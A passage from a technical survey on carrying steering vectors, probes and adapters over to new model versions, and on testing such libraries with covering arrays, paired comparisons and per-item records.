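The new probe direction is Nᵀw, and the constant w·c shifts the threshold. For example, if M doubles the first of two coordinates, the vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 1) as a steering vector but (0.5, 1) as a probe. If M is a rotation, both formulas give the same vector.

### Why independently trained models need a map

Two models with the same design and training data can still use unrelated coordinates for their activations. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine versions of Pythia-70m, a small model, trained from different random starting weights. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into recurring features and reconstructs them, on one version and applied it to the others. At most layers, its reconstructions were worse than always predicting the average activation. With one rotation fitted for each pair of models,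 the autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance.

The fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones, so a steering vector moved to the new model without a map points in an effectively random direction. In 512 dimensions, its cosine with the correct direction would typically be about 0.04 in magnitude and is as likely to be negative as positive. The vector may therefore push slightly against the intended behaviour while disturbing the rest of the model.

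When McCann moved three vectors between the Pythia models without mapping them, each changed the output probabilities 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the original model. McCann describes the effect as "inverted", but the test measured only the size of the change, so it doesn't show that the behaviour reversed.

Shared weights can make a map unnecessary. McCann trained several versions of a toy bracket-checking model with the same frozen input and output weights. A vector for bracket depth, which the output weights read directly, worked equally well in every version. Another vector needed about four times the strength, and a third reduced accuracy at a strength that had no effect in the original.

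Normalization, the rescaling of the residual stream before each layer reads it, helps explain why a rotation can be enough. If an engineer stretched one direction of the stream and adjusted the weights to compensate, a model without normalization would behave exactly as before. But when the stream is normalized, the stretch changes the lengths of different activations by different factors, and the weights can't undo that. Murphy and Brostow (2026) show in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* that only rotations and uniform scaling leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The angles within each model are therefore fixed, but two models could still have different angles. Murphy and Brostow suggest that models trained on similar data learn similar relations between concepts.

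### How much survives the mapping

McCann recommends rotating a vector before reusing it, but the steering experiments used only unrotated vectors. Murphy and Brostow tested rotated vectors on 56 directed pairs of larger models from different families. Each vector made the model more likely to produce one word. They fitted a rotation on 6,000 words, moved the vectors for 300 other words to the new model, and compared each moved vector's effects on 2,499 further words with those of the new model's own vector. At middle layers, the rank correlation was 0.78 with a rotation and 0.85 when they used ridge regression instead.

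A rotated vector therefore has similar side effects in the new model, at least for single words in base models. Rotation also preserves the cosines between vectors, so the sum of several vectors keeps the same length. This is convenient for a library, but the new model's true directions may have different cosines.

Studies disagree on whether a rotation or a general linear map fitted by least squares is better. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), rotated steering vectors did better than those translated by least squares or any other method tested, but scored 5.6 points below the new model's own vectors on a measure of steering success. A general linear map between two spaces of 4,096 dimensions has 16.8 million free entries, so it can easily fit noise if the developer has little text. Differences in the amount of text may explain the disagreement, although the studies also used different models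 and tests.

Probes seem to carry over to a new model better than steering vectors. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* fits ridge maps between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B on 12,800 neutral texts. Transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the new model's own probes. Transferred steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the new model's own vectors, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of 12 cases. Part of the loss may come from the maps, which fitted texts about the two concepts less well than neutral text.

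AUROC makes mapped probes look more reliable than they are. Suppose the new model's own probe has an AUROC of 0.97 and the mapped probe keeps 85% of the part above 0.5, which gives it an AUROC of 0.90. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread for positive and negative examples, the mapped probe catches only 30% of positive examples at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 63% for the new model's own probe.

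Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted linear maps between Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They trained the maps in both directions together, with a penalty that made each approximately undo the other. To test the maps, they ran the early layers of one model and passed the mapped activations to the later layers of the other. Prediction loss was 8% above normal when the small model ran the later layers and 39% above normal when the large one did. These losses are averages, which can hide complete failures.

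They then moved vectors that switch the answer to another European language. These worked on average, but individual vectors tended to keep either nearly all of their effect or almost none. Vectors for common languages tended to transfer better. Vectors for general formatting instructions gave weaker results. A developer would have to test every mapped item separately, even between two models from the same family.

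### Probes that use anchor examples

*Relative representations* avoid fitting a map. The developer chooses a fixed set of texts, called anchors, and describes each activation by its angles to theirs:

r(x) = [angle(h(x), h(a₁)), …, angle(h(x), h(aₖ))]

A developer can describe a text by a list with one number per anchor text, based on the angle between the text's activation and the anchor's. A rotation doesn't change angles, so two models that differ only by a rotation give every text the same list. The length of the list doesn't depend on the size of the model. A probe trained on these lists can therefore run on another model once the developer has recorded that model's activations on the anchors, which need no labels.

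Bakker and Louizos used 300 to 600 anchors and joined the activations from all layers into one vector before measuring the angles, so they didn't need to match layers between models. The table compares probes trained on the target model with probes transferred from another model. For each transfer, they chose the source probe that worked best on their other models.

| What the probe predicts | AUROC, trained on target | AUROC, transferred |
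|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, MMLU | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Correct answer, TruthfulQA | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Unsafe answer, BeaverTails prompts | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe answer, Toxic-chat prompts | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Whether a maths solution will be correct | 0.818 | 0.780 |

An MMLU probe trained on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model also scored 0.948 on the 70-billion-parameter version, close to the 0.960 of a probe trained on the larger model. A developer could therefore do much of the work on a small model.

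The method sometimes failed without any obvious warning. On TruthfulQA, every probe moved to Llama-3.2-3B scored near chance, although a probe trained on that model worked well. On GPT-OSS-20B, a transferred maths probe scored 0.524, while one trained on that model scored about 0.785. Transferred safety probes also did poorly on GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-12B, with AUROCs between 0.575 and 0.726. The BeaverTails estimates are noisy, though, because the newer models gave few unsafe answers.

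Bakker and Louizos found larger transfer losses when they measured detection at a 10% false-positive rate, which is far higher than a large library could accept. A developer still needs some labelled examples from the new model to check whether a transferred probe works, even though the transfer itself requires none.

Fifty anchored probes can share the same anchors and angles, so the extra computation doesn't grow much with the library. An existing probe needs retraining on the old model first, because its weights apply to activations, not angles. The method also can't directly carry over a steering vector.

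### Moving adapters and weight differences

Fine-tuning changes a base model's weights from W to W + Δ. If the next release has the same architecture, a developer can try adding the stored Δ to the new base weights. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) subtracted the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.0 base weights from the Llama 3.0 Instruct weights and added the difference to the Llama 3.1 base model of the same size. The table shows accuracy in percent.

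| Test | 3.0 Instruct | 3.1 base | 3.1 base + difference | 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 81.1 | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 28.8 | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 31.5 | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 64.9 | 66.8 | 65.1 | 72.9 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 76.6 | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 |

The combined model gained many of the benefits of fine-tuning without any training. But it performed only about as well as the old Instruct model, except on instruction following, so it lacked most of the new Instruct model's improvements.

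Lin and colleagues ran a narrower test that is closer to maintaining a library. They fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct separately for three languages and added each resulting change in weights to Llama 3.1 Instruct. Accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test rose from 27.7% to 43.2% for Turkish and from 27.6% to 32.3% for Malagasy. For Sinhala it fell from 33.0% to 32.3%, because Llama 3.1 Instruct was already better than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0 model, so an old item may be unnecessary after an update.

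Adding the weight difference from fine-tuning to a checkpoint too far from the original one can ruin the model. Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned five checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B on the same maths data, then added each weight difference to the final base checkpoint.

| Difference added to the final checkpoint | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 65.5% |
| From 300,000 steps into general training | 19.6% |
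| From 600,000 steps into general training | 17.3% |
| From the end of general training | 70.3% |
| From midway through the last training stage | 77.1% |
| Its own fine-tuning | 75.5% |

They conclude that transfer works best when the two base models are *linearly connected*, meaning that models on the straight line between their weights also perform well. A simple check would be to average the two sets of base weights and test whether the resulting model still works. Where training is possible, the combined model can also be a better starting point for fine-tuning than the plain base model.

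These experiments used full weight differences. A LoRA adapter also adds a difference to the model's weights, the matrix product BA, so it should face similar limits, but Lin and colleagues did not test adapters.

In independently trained models, different neurons or attention heads may do the same job, so a stored weight difference could change the wrong ones. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, reorder the old model to match the new one before moving the difference. Their method matches attention heads by their singular values, which don't depend on the order of the units inside each head, and then matches the units within each pair of heads. It requires no data or training.

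McCann's results suggest that swapping units would leave most of the mismatch in the residual stream. Among the Pythia models, the best reordering of coordinates was only about 7% closer to the fitted rotation than no reordering.

### Choosing a route

| Route | What to keep | New labels | Work on the new model | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild a steering vector | Prompts and scoring guide | Scores from a judge model | Hundreds of generations per item | The model rarely shows the behaviour |
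| Retrain a probe | Labelled examples | Only if labels describe the model's own output | One run over the examples | Old labels no longer apply |
| Map old items | Neutral texts and old activations | None to fit the map | One run over the texts, then tuning | Some items lose most of their effect |
| Reuse an anchored probe | Anchor texts and the probe | None to transfer | One run over the anchors | Near-chance ranking on some models |
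| Move a weight difference | The difference or adapter | None | One addition per matrix | Serious damage if the models are too far apart |

When the layer is already known, mapping a steering vector to the new model saves only the extraction, because the developer still has to choose a strength for each vector. For 200 vectors, that search takes 200 × 5 × 50 = 50,000 generations, whether they are mapped or rebuilt. Mapping also requires activations from the old model, so it fails if that model is no longer available and nobody saved them. For 12,800 texts and 4,096 dimensions, the saved activations take up about 210 MB per layer at 32-bit precision.

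After quantization or a short fine-tune, a developer can keep most items as they are, reset probe thresholds, and rebuild only the items that fail. Adapters and weight differences are most likely to carry over when the new model is a later release in the same line. In that case, mapping is also worth trying for probes that have drifted.

On a new base model, rebuilding steering vectors is safer than carrying them over, and the developer should retrain adapters and redo factual edits from their original data. Mapped or anchored probes can monitor the new model while the developer collects labels. They may also be the only option when the developer has had to delete a probe's training data for privacy reasons.

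## Testing a library before and after a change

After rebuilding or transferring items, a developer has to check whether each one works, whether it interferes with the others, and whether it is still worth keeping. No published source appears to describe a full testing routine for a large library, so the order of tests, the rules for retesting and the record for each item described here are a proposal drawn from smaller studies.

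### Comparing an item with a prompt

An item adds upkeep, so it should first have to beat a simple instruction in the prompt. Wu, Arora and colleagues made this comparison on a large scale (Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*). They tried to make Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers. For each model they used two layers, with 500 concepts per layer and ten everyday instructions per concept. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

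score = 3/(1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three gives zero.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompt written by another language model | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a light form of fine-tuning that changes activations | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering vector | 0.543 |
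| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| Probe direction used for steering | 0.098 |

Probes did much better at the task they are built for, detecting concepts. Difference-of-means probes had an average AUROC of 0.942, slightly above the 0.929 from prompting a separate language model.

Since then, trained steering methods have overtaken prompting on AxBench in several cases. In *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), Heyman and Vandeputte found that a steering prompt changes activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others. They trained a vector and a gate at every layer to imitate this pattern. Bao and colleagues also tested their prompt-only vectors on AxBench.

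| Concept set | Prompt | Steering | Source of steering result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.803 | Bao and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.871 | Heyman and Vandeputte |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.905 | Bao and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 1.120 | Heyman and Vandeputte |
| Qwen2.5-32B, layer 32 | 1.060 | 1.102 | Bao and colleagues |

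AxBench leaves out most side effects, and the advantage disappears when a test includes them. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on the two Gemma models and averaged eleven kinds of damage, including losses in knowledge, maths, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. Any activation-steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage overall. The average gives every kind of damage equal weight, so a developer who cares about only a few of them could reach a different conclusion.

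Whether steering works as well as prompting also depends on the behaviour. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) set targets at three levels of detail. For personality, the broadest target might be autonomy, the next language about making one's own choices, and the narrowest the word "self-authored". On Gemma 2 9B, difference-of-means vectors scored about as well as prompts at the two broader levels (3.10 against 2.99 and 3.10 against 3.21, out of 4) but far worse at the narrowest (0.05 against 3.17). In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) found that steering Llama 3.1 8B slightly beat prompting it for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9 out of 100) but did far worse at imitating public figures (51.4 against 89.1), which requires knowledge as well as tone.

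Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) point out in *Steering LLMs?* that prompting can seem an unfair baseline for steering, because developers train LLMs to follow instructions. That matters when judging steering as a research method, but a developer choosing between steering and prompting only needs to know which works better.

Prompts have side effects too. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, asked models to rewrite texts and measured reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary and length. They split each error into two parts:

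- *Miscalibration* is the error along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change.
- *Orthogonality* is the change at right angles to the request, divided by the size of the whole change.

Suppose a user wants difficulty to rise by 0.4 and nothing else to change, but difficulty and formality both rise by 0.3. Miscalibration is the 0.1 shortfall divided by the requested 0.4, or 0.25. Orthogonality is the unrequested change of 0.3 divided by the 0.42 length of the total change, or 0.71. The best Llama model had a median orthogonality of 0.718, so even a strong model typically made about as much unrequested change as requested change. Measuring the two errors separately would also be useful for steering vectors, because adjusting a vector's strength can correct miscalibration but usually not orthogonality.

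A fair comparison tests the plain model, the model with a prompt, the model with the item, and the model with both, since their effects can add up. When Heyman and Vandeputte combined prompts with a single-layer version of their method, accuracy on formatting instructions across four models rose from 62–86% to 83–93%, with a small loss of coherence. An item may also be worth keeping because users cannot easily override it. When Bao and colleagues tested methods against prompts that told the model to avoid the concept, prompting was the least robust method.

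### From one item to the whole library

An item that beats the prompt can go through five further tests:

1. Run it alone, at the strength and with the gate it will have in use. Measure its intended effect and its side effects.
2. Run it in pairs with the items most likely to be active at the same time.
3. Run the whole library as deployed, on a sample of real requests.
4. Remove each item in turn from the whole library and run the same requests again.
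5. Test general capabilities with the library on and off, including problems that need long answers.

For a pair A and B, let y be the average score for some behaviour. The interference is

y(A and B) − y(A) − y(B) + y(neither)

Suppose humour scores 1.5 without steering, 2.5 with A, 1.5 with B and 1.7 with both. The interference is −0.8. B has no effect on humour by itself, but it removes most of A's effect. Comparing only the combined score with the unsteered score would show a small rise but not the conflict.

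Removing one item at a time takes only 200 runs for 200 items, and shows what each item contributes when the rest are present. If an item's gate opens on 1% of requests, a random sample of 10,000 contains only about 100 that matter for that item, so it is better to test on logged requests where the gate opened. When two items do the same job, removing either one alone changes nothing because the other takes over, so both can look unnecessary even though deleting both would lose the behaviour.

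Capability tests have to be separate from tests of each item's effect, because edits can still appear successful in a model that no longer answers exam questions. The test requests should also resemble real ones. When Yang and colleagues switched from English to four other languages on Gemma 2 2B, steering with difference-of-means vectors produced the concept as strongly as before, but the responses' loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61 on a two-point scale.

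### Why testing every combination fails

A library of 200 items has 19,900 pairs and 1,313,400 triples. At 200 answers per combination, testing every pair takes about 4 million answers, and testing every triple takes about 263 million. At the speed of Ong and colleagues' side-effect measurements, this would take about 6,300 GPU-hours for the pairs and 410,000 for the triples. Testing each item at three strengths would multiply these totals by 9 for pairs and 27 for triples.

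Telephone companies had a similar problem when they added optional services. Call waiting and call forwarding each work alone, but both respond to a call on a busy line, so the phone system needs a rule for which one acts when a customer has both. Software engineers call this the *feature-interaction problem*.

Maintainers can often avoid testing every combination of settings because most failures involve only a few. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a NASA system in which 67% of failures depended on a single setting, 93% on at most two, and 98% on at most three. No failure in the systems it reviews depended on more than six.

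### Covering arrays

A *covering array* is a short list of tests in which every combination of values for any two settings appears at least once. Stronger versions do the same for any three or more. This one covers all pairs of ten items, A to J, where 1 means on and 0 means off:

| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
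| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each item is on in three of the last five tests, and no two items have the same three. Any two sets of three tests out of five must overlap, so every pair of items is on together at least once. Because the sets differ, each item is also on at least once while the other is off, and both are off in test 1. Six tests therefore cover every on/off combination of each pair, while testing every combination of all ten items would take 1,024. Kuhn and colleagues show an array that covers all triples of ten on/off settings in 13 tests.

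Arrays grow slowly as settings are added. For n settings with v values each, the number of tests needed to cover every combination of t settings is roughly proportional to vᵗ log n. The method used for the table covers all 19,900 pairs of 200 items in 11 tests by assigning each item to a different set of six tests from the last ten.

But each of those ten tests switches on an average of 120 items. With 120 steering vectors on, the text would probably be incoherent, and the developer would learn nothing about any pair. If each test can switch on at most three items, it covers at most three pairs, so the library needs at least 6,634 tests. With a limit of ten items, it needs at least 443. The savings are therefore much smaller for steering vectors than for ordinary software settings.

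A gate or an application's own rules may make many pairs impossible, which shortens the list. According to IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing*, existing tools handle hundreds of settings and can exclude disallowed combinations. A developer can also start from existing tests. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* describes how to calculate the share of combinations that any set of tests covers, even one that wasn't designed to cover combinations. Applying the same count to request logs would show which pairs of items occur in practice.

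### Which assumptions hold for steering strengths

Covering arrays work well for items that are simply on or off, such as adapters called by name, but less well for steering vectors.

A covering array needs a few fixed values for each setting, but steering strength is continuous. A developer could test it at off, normal and maximum, but would miss a problem that appears only between two of those values. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) addresses this by combining a covering array for the discrete settings with an automatic search for failures over the continuous ones.

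The rule that few settings cause most failures may not hold either. NIST (2019) contrasts software testing, where many settings lead to a pass or a fail, with classical experiments, where a few variables raise or lower a measured output. A steering library has many settings, like software, but its outputs are measured, as in a classical experiment. Small side effects can therefore add up across many vectors even if every pair passes its test, so the developer also has to test the whole library on real requests.

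Software tests usually give the same result each time, but a language model's answers vary, so each row of the array needs many prompts. The developer also needs a way to recognise a wrong result. Kuhn and colleagues call this the oracle problem, and their easiest solution is to check only for crashes. The equivalent for a language model is to check for repetitive or incoherent text. A program can easily do this, and can also check rules such as "the answer is in Spanish", but most behaviours need a judge.

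### How many prompts a test needs

The most efficient design runs the same prompts with and without an item and compares the two scores for each prompt. This removes the differences in difficulty between prompts. If the difference in scores has standard deviation σ and the developer wants to detect an average effect of size δ, the number of prompts is about

n = (z₁ + z₂)²σ²/δ²

Here z₁ depends on the acceptable risk of a false alarm and z₂ on the acceptable risk of missing a real effect. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84.

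Testing many items requires a stricter limit. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, testing 200 items with no real effect would give about ten false alarms, and testing all 19,900 pairs of them would give about 1,000. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. The next table uses an assumed σ of 1 point on a four-point scale, with results rounded to the nearest ten.

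| Effect to detect | Prompts, one test | Prompts per test, 200 tests | Prompts per test, 19,900 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 30 | 80 | 120 |
| 0.2 points | 200 | 510 | 770 |
| 0.1 points | 780 | 2,030 | 3,080 |

Correcting for 19,900 tests instead of one roughly quadruples the number of prompts required per test, and so does halving the effect size to be detected. Ong and colleagues found typical side effects of 0.20 to 0.25 points, so a test with 30 prompts would miss most of them. Detecting interference takes about twice as many prompts as detecting a single effect of the same size, because the interference formula combines four noisy scores instead of two.

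The Bonferroni correction makes sense when a failed test blocks a release. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Ong and colleagues used, is less strict and misses fewer real problems, so it suits a first screening. A few false alarms do little harm if the developer repeats the test on new prompts.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a paired comparison over 500 AxBench concepts in which a small adapter scored 0.047 lower than LoRA, with an interval of 0.021 to 0.072 for the difference. With 50 concepts, the interval would be about three times as wide and would include zero, so the comparison would not detect a difference of that size.

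A benchmark that ranks methods reliably can also be too noisy to judge a single item. Wu and colleagues used five of each concept's ten instructions to choose the steering strength and the other five for the final score. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points across instructions, the average of five has a standard error of 0.36. Five instructions per concept are plenty when averaging over 500 concepts, but far too few to decide whether one vector beats a prompt.

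They chose the strength on separate prompts, which also avoids overestimating its effect. When 14 strengths are tried on a small set of prompts, the best one does well partly by luck, so its score on those prompts is too high.

Adding prompts is usually better than generating more answers to each one. Suppose an item's effect varies between prompts with variance 1, and repeated answers to the same prompt add another variance of 1. With 400 answers in total, 100 prompts answered four times each give a standard error of 0.11, while 400 prompts answered once each give 0.07.

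Testing on more prompts reduces the judge's random errors but not its consistent ones. A judge that scores long answers higher will underrate a steering vector for brevity, no matter how many answers it scores. People can expose this bias by rating a sample of the answers without knowing which version produced them.

Excluding bad results can also mislead. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) applied a minimum quality standard to AxBench answers. When the standard became stricter, one method's average improvement rose from 96% to 119%, only because the concepts it handled badly were excluded. A developer should count an item that fails the quality check as a failure and keep it in the average.

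A test that finds no significant loss of capabilities may have missed a real one. Suppose adding the library corrects the model's answers on 5% of exam questions and makes its answers wrong on another 5%. With 1,000 questions, the uncertainty in the overall change in accuracy is about ±2 points. Reducing it to ±0.5 takes about 15,400 questions. The developer should decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable, and approve the library only if the whole uncertainty interval lies within that limit.

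### What each change should trigger

After a model update, the developer should first test the new model with the library off. If maths scores fall even then, the library's items may not be responsible. The developer can then compare the library's effect on the old and new models to see whether the items work differently on the new model.

| Change | Test before release | Test next |
|---|---|---|
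| New item, or a new strength for an old one | The item alone, its common pairs, and probes that read after it | Whole library, with and without the item |
| Item removed | Every item whose record lists it as a dependency | Whole library |
| Quantization or new server settings | False-positive rate of every probe, and a sample of other items | All items of any kind that failed |
| Fine-tuning or a related release | Every probe threshold, every item's main effect, and capabilities | Common pairs, then removal of each item |
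| New base model | Every item as if it were new, starting with the prompt comparison | All later stages |
| New kinds of request or a new system prompt | Gates and probe thresholds | Items whose gates now open more often |

Probes need a threshold check even when their AUROC has not changed. The comparison between each item and a prompt is worth repeating after every major release, because a prompt alone may be enough for a model that follows instructions better.

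### Using forecasts to decide what to test first

When there isn't time to test everything at once, a developer can rank items by

priority = chance of failure × harm from failure

and divide by the cost of the test if costs differ a lot. Suppose a brevity vector has a 40% chance of failing and a harm of 1, and a weapons probe has a 5% chance and a harm of 20. Their priorities are 0.4 and 1, so the probe comes first.

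Duan's predictor could estimate how likely a probe is to fail, and Ong and colleagues' forecast could rank possible side effects. Both are useful for deciding which tests to run first, but neither is accurate enough to justify leaving an item untested.

Simple measurements on the training examples give mixed results. Across 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found no correlation between a vector's success and the distance between its positive and negative examples (r = −0.045), but Braun found that vectors worked better when the two groups separated clearly along the line between their averages. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) uses a similar measure of separation, d′, to narrow the search for a layer and strength. The findings may disagree because a large distance means little if the examples within each group are widely scattered. d′ takes this scatter into account.

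A developer should reserve part of the budget for items chosen at random from the bottom of the ranking. If the developer tests 60 of these and all pass, the failure rate among the low-ranked items is probably below 5%. If several fail, the forecast is unreliable and the developer has to test the rest.

### Correction cascades

Fixing a failed item by adding another can make a library harder and harder to change. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015) describes this problem. A team that has a model for one problem needs to solve a slightly different one, so it trains a small second model to correct the first one's output. Later it adds a third to correct the second. In this *correction cascade*, each added model depends on the errors of those before it, so improving an early one can make the whole system worse.

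The same could happen with steering vectors. Suppose a model's answers average 100 words, and a friendliness vector adds 30. Someone adds a brevity vector tuned to remove 30, which brings the average back to 100. A colleague then replaces the friendliness vector with one that adds no words. The average falls to 70, even though the new vector does better than the old one in every test run on it alone. The brevity vector now needs retuning, and so would any third vector added since to restore details lost to brevity.

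Some methods, such as training steering vectors in sequence, create these dependencies by design. Dependencies also arise when a developer tunes a new item with the whole library switched on. Testing each item both alone and in the library helps to reveal them. In the example, the brevity vector alone would cut answers to 70 words, which was not the intended length.

Sculley and colleagues recommend building the correction into the original model, or accepting the extra work of a separate model for the new problem. The equivalent for a library is to rebuild the friendliness vector so that it doesn't lengthen answers. If a quick correction is unavoidable, the developer should record which item it corrects and retest it whenever that item changes.

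### A record for each item

These tests are only repeatable if the developer has stored the settings and results. The example below is for an invented brevity vector.

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact checkpoint, number format and chat template | Release 3.1, 16-bit, template 4 |
| Place | Layer and token positions | Layer 14, all answer tokens |
| Setting | Strength or threshold, and any gate | α = 4, on when the user asks for a summary |
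| Source data | Examples, code and random seed | 150 prompt pairs, version 2 |
| Test results | Scores alone and in the library, with intervals and the prompt's score | 38% shorter alone, 31% in the library, 25% with a prompt |
| Known conflicts | Items that interfere with it or depend on it | Weakens the "give examples" vector |
| Owner | Person who decides on repairs | Support team lead |
| Condition for removal | Result or date that ends its use | A prompt shortens answers by at least 30% |

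The developer should record the number format and chat template as part of the model version because either can change activations even when the weights stay the same. The developer should also keep individual test results, since an average can hide one item breaking while another recovers.

Writing the condition for removal in advance makes it easier to retire an item that someone worked hard to build. Other reasonable conditions are that no request has used the item for three months, or that it has no owner. Before deleting an item, the developer should run the library without it and retest every item that depends on it. The source data costs little to store and lets the developer rebuild the item if a later model needs it.
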